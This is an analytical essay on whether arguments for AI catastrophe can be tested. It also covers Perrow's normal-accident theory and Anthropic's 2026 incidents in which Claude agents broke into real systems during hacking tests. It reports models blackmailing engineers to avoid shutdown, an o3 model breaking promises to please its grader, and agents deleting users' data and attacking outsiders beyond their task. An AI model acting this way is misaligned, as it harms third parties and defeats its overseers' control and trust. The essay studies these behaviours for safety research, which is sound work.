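In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on that stake.

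They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should also have consequences for the AIs that people are training now. If a theory has consequences only for future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would make such capable systems friendly, and that the two have responded to each surprise by saying their theory allowed for it all along.

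Barnett and colleagues compare present AIs to a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because billions of people have shared food and very few of them were poisoners. We have no similar record of what AIs do when nobody can stop or punish them.

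They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on genes, which contain very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network directly. They therefore think training is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably think so too. S.K., a commenter who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, replies that upbringing has had less success in discouraging extramarital sex. Both examples seem right, and they suggest that how well training works depends on what other drives it competes with.

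### Human or alien?

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour in the listed edge cases is distinctly human. Hitler was a person, and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

But neither side said beforehand what would count as alien. Language models learn from so much human writing that almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done or imagined. If any resemblance makes a drive human, the theory that models have human drives is as hard to refute as its rival. As an example of a drive that is hard to call human, S.K. gives the obsession with spirals that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model developed and encouraged users to post about. Someone determined to call it human could still compare it to the obsessions of mystics.

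The label also matters less than the essay suggests. S.K. points out that if AIs had human drives, making them safe might be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. People need to know whether an AI with great power would use it to harm them.

### A class fixed in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the charge of unfalsifiability by noting that their claim is about AIs able to overpower humanity. Today's chatbots can't do that, so a friendly chatbot is no more a counterexample to their claim than a chess engine was to Omohundro's argument. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch one doing so. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing.

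This answer does well on the timing question. Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper were already about systems far more capable than any that existed then. Around 2008, Yudkowsky was also warning that an AI might exceed human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his blog post about the book of the same name, that he and most of his colleagues thought these worries comically premature at the time. Friendly chatbots came more than a decade later, so Yudkowsky didn't add the condition about superhuman ability to explain them away.

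The claim's restriction to certain training methods is newer. The 2025 book concerns AIs made with methods like the present ones, which hardly anyone could have described in 2008. But the restriction isn't a retreat either, because no superintelligence has appeared that it would exclude.

The remaining accusation is that the pair fit each new result to the theory afterwards. This is a definitional retreat only if a new result refuted an earlier claim. To show that Yudkowsky had made such a claim, a critic would have to quote him saying, before language models, that any system able to converse and reason as well as today's would be hard to make friendly. Barnett and colleagues quote only the book and its supplement. If he said nothing about such systems, their friendliness doesn't refute him, but it also doesn't support his theory as a successful prediction would have.

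Having the power to defeat humanity is different from wanting to use it, so evaluators could in principle judge an AI's power from its skill at hacking, research and persuasion without knowing what it would do with that power. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* says that apparent friendliness probably won't last once an AI matures and invents new technology. The weak point in this claim is the word "mature". If a very capable AI stayed friendly for years and a defender replied that it hadn't matured yet, the only way to tell whether an AI was mature would be to check whether it had turned on people, which would make the claim true by definition.

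Other writers have drawn boundaries that are easier to check. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* limits its warning of an AI takeover to models trained on a wide variety of tasks using human feedback and other measures of performance. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is about AIs "capable of hard, novel science", and argues that current methods are unlikely to make them safe, but not that no method could. Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to produce, suggests that some present systems can do such science or are close to it. Anyone who defends the second argument now has to count those systems as evidence or explain what else "hard, novel science" was supposed to include.

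### Knowing the end but not the way

Yudkowsky has also replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Climate scientists can say roughly how warm the world will be in 2100 under given emissions, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Similarly, *Resources for Part II* presents the book's story of how an AI might kill everyone as one of many ways things could go, and stresses that it "isn't a prediction".

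This is a fair point about details, but knowledge of an endpoint usually implies something about the path to it. If the world is going to be much warmer in 2100, most decades before then should be warmer than the last, and scientists can check their models against the decades that have passed. Similarly, if training reliably gives AIs goals that diverge from their developers' wishes in new conditions, researchers should find some of this in present models, and more of it as conditions become less like training. A defender who denies this needs to explain how anyone knows the endpoint.

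One possible explanation is that the change comes suddenly. The turkey in Bowen Xu's example got no warning from its daily meals, because a farmer who plans to kill a turkey feeds it as well as one who doesn't. But the turkey could have learned more by finding out why the farmer was feeding it. Researchers can likewise investigate why a model behaves well, instead of counting how often it does.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Their example of a middle case is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through this middle range, where people can find and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, answers that the book's central argument doesn't need a sudden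 jump, and that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly.

That may be so, but slow progress would make the argument easier to test, because researchers would have years to study systems just short of the dangerous level. A defender of the argument would have less reason to dismiss those systems' behaviour as irrelevant. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien drives are a real concern but finds them less worrying in AIs of intermediate ability, and these AIs might help people make stronger ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI just short of the dangerous level has good reason to wait before acting on such drives.

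### Claims that are fatal to test

The book's claim would be false if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive and in charge decades later. That possible outcome answers Flew's question about what would count against the claim, so the claim isn't a tautology. But if the claim is true, anyone who tested it this way would die.

Many sensible claims have this problem. Nobody can test whether an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation, but the claim is still meaningful, and researchers can study parts of it, such as how much smoke burning cities produce. The claim about superintelligence also has parts. A Lawfare review of the book says the claim depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman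 AI. Experiments on present models bear mainly on the first question.

### Does the model care about its grader?

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, have found a way to investigate why a model behaves well. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

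Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared them. If G is the grader, D is the other party (users or developers) and R is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is:

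R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*)

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so nothing else favored one over another. To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users.

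They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was clearer on some tests than others. The results changed much less across versions when the documents left out the grader and set users against OpenAI's leadership.

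In another experiment, the choice was between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
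|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% |

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. This should worry anyone who relies on good behaviour as evidence, because a tester who saw only the bottom right-hand condition would find that the model kept its word 91% of the time, and might think that more training had made it more honest.

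This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that good behaviour can have the wrong cause. It also weakens the charge that their theory has no consequences for present systems, since the result is roughly what one would expect if training instils a stand-in for what developers want. But it fits badly with their statement that an AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". Højmark and colleagues expected models to attend to the grader because doing so earns a high score in almost any training task, and Barnett and colleagues already list gaming the reward among the most plausible risks. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the experiment can't show whether such training would have removed the problem.

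### Training that carried over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied whether safety training in one kind of situation would improve behaviour in others. They began with the kind of behaviour that comes first on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. In fictional tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

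Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very similar to the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests didn't improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits, so a developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the problem was solved.

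Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. The AI was under no temptation and took no actions. Training on these examples matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

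In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about those values and on stories of AIs behaving well, few of which concerned blackmail. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements also persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making models harmless.

These results count against the view that training can produce good behaviour only in familiar situations. They also suggest that the original blackmail had a more ordinary cause than an alien drive. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

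The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations. They don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, which is closer to what Højmark and colleagues studied. They also say that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could receive identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as proof that the same training can produce different goals. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the researchers determined the values by choosing the documents.

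Both sides should accept this kind of evidence, though it could weaken either side's case. If training keeps carrying over to increasingly unfamiliar situations as models become more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident. They can still say, as their supplement does, that a superintelligence might rewrite itself or run on entirely new algorithms, but the more they rely on this, the less they can cite the failings of Claude and Grok as evidence. If good behaviour increasingly turns out to depend on what models believe about their graders, even after safety training, Barnett and colleagues should stop treating the friendliness of chatbots as direct evidence against the theory.

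### What a date adds

The book's title gives no date, so if nobody builds a superintelligence for a century, its claim will go untested for that long. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given a timeframe. In a lecture in Toronto on November 9, 2026, transcribed in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

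Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He has since become more pessimistic, which shows that he revises his view in response to events, but not that he interprets them correctly.

He clearly defines a takeover and sets a deadline, so by November 2029 everyone should know whether one has happened, but they still won't know whether he was right. He says he has no quantitative model and any number would express a subjective opinion. In September, he did give figures of 4% over one year and 15% over three in his *personal statement on joining the openai board*. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports these figures alongside the lecture, in which he called the risk "exceptionally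 high" even with realistic government responses. A 15% chance of losing control of the world is already exceptionally high, so listeners can't tell from these words whether his estimate had risen.

Suppose three years pass without a takeover. Someone who had put the risk at 15% gave this outcome a probability of 85%, and someone who had put it at 1% gave it 99%. The outcome would favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 99 to 85, which is weak evidence. Christiano's most alarming figure, "something like a coin flip", would be easier to test, but it applies only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, without any significant precautions.

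Even a prediction of certain takeover by 2029 could fail for reasons that have little to do with AIs' goals. If superintelligence took longer to arrive, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would remain untested. Separate forecasts about ability therefore help. Christiano gave one on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast later that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, on the blog thezvi, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nothing slows development, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He also told his Toronto audience that he puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier.

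One such forecast can't show whether he is well calibrated, but people can score a long series of them without waiting for a disaster. If an AI with that much power appears and leaves people in charge, that will be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than any number of well-behaved chatbots, provided nobody then decides it wasn't a real superintelligence.

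## Industrial accidents: forty years of dispute over "normal accidents"

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about its dangers is indirect. Nuclear reactors, refineries and airliners, by contrast, have decades of recorded accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a certain kind of accident is inherent in some of these systems, however good the equipment and careful the staff. Researchers still disagree about whether any accident record could show he was wrong.

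### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow developed the idea in a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains how several small failures combined on March 28, 1979:

1. A faulty valve let water into the wrong part of the system that purified the plant's water, and the main pumps supplying the steam generators stopped.
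2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boiled dry within minutes.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The control room indicator showed it as closed, because it reported the signal to the valve and not the valve's actual position.
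4. An emergency system pumped in more water. The operators saw readings rise in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They feared that it would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency flow by about half.
5. The water level fell below the top of the fuel, and part of the core melted.

More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The National Academies put the eventual cost of the cleanup at more than a billion dollars.

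Each failure was ordinary, but the operators couldn't work out how the failures fitted together in time to act. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of the system. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, or in ways operators can't see or understand at the time. One of his examples is a tanker whose adjacent compartments interacted in a way nobody had designed. After the tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, oil leaked from the damaged tank into the pump room, and from there into the hot engine room, where the vapour exploded.

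*Tight coupling* means that trouble spreads faster than people can respond. In a tightly coupled plant, the process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, there is little slack, and the only backups are those that the designers provided. Perrow placed industries on a chart of the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
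| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, mines, research firms |

Perrow argued that in a system that is both highly complex and tightly coupled, failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He called this a *normal accident*, or system accident. In a *component failure accident*, by contrast, something breaks and causes harm in a way that people could have foreseen. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow didn't think that better management could solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, and he could find no way for an organisation to have both.

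In the terms used here, Perrow's claim is universal: every system with enough of both properties will have a normal accident sooner or later. But the risk need not be inherent in a whole industry. Perrow wrote that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, without turning it into a different industry. Reactor designs also vary. The one at Three Mile Island gave operators two or three minutes before the steam generators boiled dry, whereas he reports that other manufacturers' designs allowed fifteen or thirty minutes for the equivalent process. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow nevertheless argued that society should abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could divide them into independent modules. That is a claim about engineering, and it may not hold for later designs.

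### What a good record can show

If a chemical plant runs for fifty years without a normal accident, a defender of the theory could say that the plant wasn't complex enough or that its accident hasn't happened yet.

Perrow does well on the timing question for the industries on his chart, because he published it in 1984. The independence question is harder, because complexity consists largely of interactions that nobody expects, and people often discover those only when something goes wrong. Tight coupling is easier to assess in advance, since an engineer can check for most signs of it in a plant's design, for example by calculating how fast a steam generator will boil dry. But Perrow placed the industries by his own judgement and acknowledged that there was no reliable way to measure either property. He also wrote that an accident can reveal a system to be more tightly coupled than anyone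 had realised. If accidents can raise a system's score, we should expect systems with high scores to have had accidents.

Whether "not yet" is a reasonable reply depends on how often the accidents are supposed to happen. Perrow said that "normal" did not refer to frequency, since it is normal for us to die but we do it only once. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, point out that no accident-free record can exclude a future normal accident, and conclude that the theory doesn't appear to be falsifiable.

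In 1981, however, Perrow had made a much bolder claim. He expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, which he counted as 400 years of reactor operation. This is a rate of 0.04 per reactor per year. If accidents happen independently at a rate λ, the probability of having none in N reactor-years is:

e^(−λN)

For Perrow's forecast, λN is 16, so five years without an accident had a probability of about one in nine million. Such a record would have refuted him. Had he predicted one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the same record would have had a probability of 96% and shown almost nothing. His forecast's weakness was that he didn't define a near accident and thought close study of any accident would show that only luck had kept it from being worse.

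Silvast and Kelman also object that analysts can often define the system so that a normal accident did or didn't happen. Perrow's account of Three Mile Island shows how much this choice matters. He describes the plant as tightly coupled, which let the failures spread, but the nuclear industry as loosely coupled, which kept warnings at other plants from reaching the operators. Both descriptions may be true, but an analyst who can choose the system after the accident will nearly always find the kind of coupling that explains it.

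### The disasters that Perrow excluded

Perrow didn't count most famous industrial disasters as normal accidents. In the book, he classed the Santa Barbara oil spill, the toxic waste at Love Canal and the dioxin release at Seveso, in Italy, as component failures. According to Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), in the 1999 edition he blamed the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl on serious failures by managers. In 2012 Perrow also excluded Fukushima, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

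Perrow had distinguished normal accidents from component failures from the start, so these exclusions don't by themselves mean that he narrowed his theory. A component failure at a complex plant neither refutes nor supports the claim that such plants will also have normal accidents, but the exclusions leave few examples that do support it. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too vague to identify exactly which ones.

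Perrow's reason for excluding Fukushima may also exclude Three Mile Island, his own best example of a normal accident. He wrote in 2012 that in a normal accident "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, had not. The company had just admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Three Mile Island had similar lapses. An engineer had described the danger in a report to the regulator sixteen months before the accident, and the plant's staff had taken three backup pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. In 1981 Perrow called this state of affairs "fairly normal" in complex industries.

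Perrow could answer that TEPCO chose to ignore its warnings, whereas people at Three Mile Island had merely given warnings a low priority. That difference is real, but it concerns managers' intentions, not complexity or coupling. His verdict on Fukushima had also changed, since the abstract of his article *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) presented it as the kind of cascading disaster that normal accidents produce. In 2012 he recalled his 1984 prediction of a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and noted that two had since occurred, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Both support his warning about nuclear power, but if neither was a normal accident, they don't support the theory on which he based it.

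### Somebody always left a valve shut

People who think that all accidents are preventable can protect their view just as easily. After any accident, investigators can find a part that failed, a rule that someone broke or a warning that someone ignored. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor at Three Mile Island, blamed the operators, and so did the presidential commission, although it also found fault with nearly everyone else involved.

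Perrow called many such mistakes "retrospective errors", because they became errors only once people knew the outcome. The operators cut the emergency flow when their instruments showed no shortage of water in the core, and nobody would have investigated that decision if it had worked. Warnings also look clearer after an accident. American nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. To show that one warning should have prevented an accident, an investigator has to explain how people could have picked it out from the rest.

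In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins argues that it wasn't, and that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain it well enough. An earlier warning supports him. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. They found the cause in time, partly because the plant was running at only about 9% capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then asked the company to warn other plants against cutting the flow too early. Their memo went from office to office for over a year, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the engineers had identified the mistake before the Three Mile Island operators made it.

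Perrow knew about the memo and drew a different conclusion. He wrote that the memo was held up because some of the company's experts feared that following it would overfill the system. Another plant followed the new instructions a few months after the accident, and they proved dangerous. The revised version was closer to the old rule.

Hopkins is probably right that better communication could have prevented this accident, but that doesn't refute Perrow's theory. Investigators may be able to name a change that would have prevented each past accident, even if no set of changes would prevent all future ones. To show that normal accidents are operational, someone would have to make the changes and then run complex, tightly coupled plants long enough to show that the accident rate had fallen below a stated level.

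*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers a third explanation, that staff at Three Mile Island had improvised workarounds for small faults for years, until the workarounds became standard practice. The reactor that melted had been in commercial operation for only three months, so any habits that were years old must have come from elsewhere in the industry.

### Aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and refineries

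In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing. This looks like the mixture of central and local control that Perrow thought impossible.

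Such records count against Perrow only if the systems are complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control is a poor counterexample, because he had already said that it had become less complex and less tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, although they also find Perrow too pessimistic. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) complain that the debate confuses reliability with safety. When a chemical reactor overheated at Seveso, for example, a safety device worked as intended and protected the plant, but it did so by releasing dioxin that drifted over the neighbouring community.

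The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because the military gave safety a high priority and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at something climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

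Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, but near misses can support either side. Perrow describes how a faulty 46-cent chip made early-warning computers report a missile attack. The chip corrupted a routine message sent to confirm that the channel worked, so a safety feature helped to cause the false alarm. But satellites and radar showed no missiles, and officers recognised the mistake within three minutes, which is how backups are supposed to work. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied to Sagan that the group had never claimed organisations could avoid all accidents. To tell the theories apart, both sides would have had to say beforehand how many near misses they expected.

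Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory statistically. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests since 1984. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found that accidental releases of hazardous substances were related to the resources available to each refinery (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about one such sample in a hundred. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, on the same refineries, controlled for complexity and coupling, which requires a score for each refinery. It found that capital spending on health, environment and safety was not significantly linked to either releases or injuries.

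"Validated" is too strong, because the result concerns resources, which Wolf connects with coupling, and doesn't address complexity. Many of the releases may also have been component failures, since a leak needn't involve any surprising interaction. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can come from managers' budgets as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, a company could loosen it by paying for more slack, and part of the risk is operational.

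The effect of complexity on refinery accidents is also hard to isolate. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. If those refineries have more accidents, it may be because they have more pipes or because their pipes are older.

### Applying the theory to AI

In 2018 Matthijs Maas argued that AI, including systems built for one narrow purpose, is prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his argument that AI systems are complex, opaque and fast, while their designers have competing objectives and race against each other. It lists remedies that include making AI easier to interpret, restricting its autonomy and speed, and limiting its role in important social functions. Like the changes to air traffic control, these would reduce complexity or coupling.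 So the risk may be inherent in some ways of using AI but not in AI itself.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) consider AI systems already highly complex and expect them to become tightly coupled as more algorithms interact directly, a prediction that people could check. Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) goes further, stating that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale. If a system without accidents can always be called too small, this claim can't be tested, just as it couldn't be if the system could always be called "not complex enough". Complexity and coupling would then no longer distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

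Other writers use the theory without treating accidents as unavoidable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes failure as a "normal" behaviour of a system, but adds that designers would probably have removed it had they foreseen it, so each failure becomes operational once someone has found it. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, uses the Berkeley research to answer Perrow and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. *Machine Failing* (2024) compares both theories in a study of military accidents and looks for causes in how armed forces buy and develop software.

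None of these works reports scoring AI systems for complexity and coupling and then comparing the scores with later accidents. Most infer the two properties from general features of AI, such as speed and opacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful. It requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to describe the relevant interactions.

Developers could do some of this before deployment. To assess coupling, they could compare how long people need to notice an agent's mistake with how long they have before the mistake becomes irreversible. To assess complexity, they could list the interactions they expect and pay outsiders to look for others. Scoring the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 would be a weaker test, because the scorers would already know what those agents did.

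## AI agents that broke into real systems: faulty test or faulty model

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test environment had a configuration error, and Anthropic at first treated the incidents as mainly an operational problem. It withdrew that judgement after running experiments on the models.

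### Four break-ins

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the error gave it access to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

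- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used what one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and deleted users' data.
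- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a second configuration error kept the test running. It tried seven more times to quit, and also broke into a third party's system.

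### The gate and the dog

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar drew the same lesson from these incidents as from an earlier break-in by an OpenAI model, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker. On this view, the configuration error caused the harm, and sealing the tests properly removes the risk. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes a second camp, which thinks such break-ins expose a deeper problem in the models.

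Suppose someone leaves a garden gate open, and a dog runs out and bites a postman. The open gate explains how the dog got into the street, but not why it bit him. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the dog had a disposition to bite even while the gate was shut. The open gate and the passing postman were *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that brought out the behaviour.

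Write M for the configuration error, D for a disposition to attack outsiders in pursuit of a task, and H for the harm. On the second camp's view, the harm needed both:

H → (M ∧ D)

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet (¬M → ¬H). Both camps can accept this, so it can't settle their dispute. But anyone who wants to call the incidents operational can always point to the error, M, and stop there, much as Babcock & Wilcox pointed to the operators at Three Mile Island. To learn about D, researchers have to leave the error in place and change something else, such as what the model knows.

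### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to operational failures", because the models so often called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. Unlike Flew's chauvinist, Anthropic openly gave up its earlier claim.

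According to the assessment, two faults in the models are to blame. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps going even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. So the model could recognise the signs but rarely did so while working on the task.

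The researchers also edited the evidence to look more real and replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. When a line of output explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

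In another set of replays, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

The test was more at fault in the other incidents. Opus 4.7 went on to engage with the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with extra proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. None of the original instructions specified which systems were in scope, so clearer ones would probably have prevented much of the damage. When the research model was offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always took it within four turns of losing its target. Without that offer,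 it spared the real company in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to do so looks lucky.

Anthropic concluded that the configuration error was the "proximate cause" but that it exposed a second failure, misaligned behaviour that the company's checks before release had missed. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, but this conclusion is less flattering than the one it replaced.

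### A test with internet access on purpose

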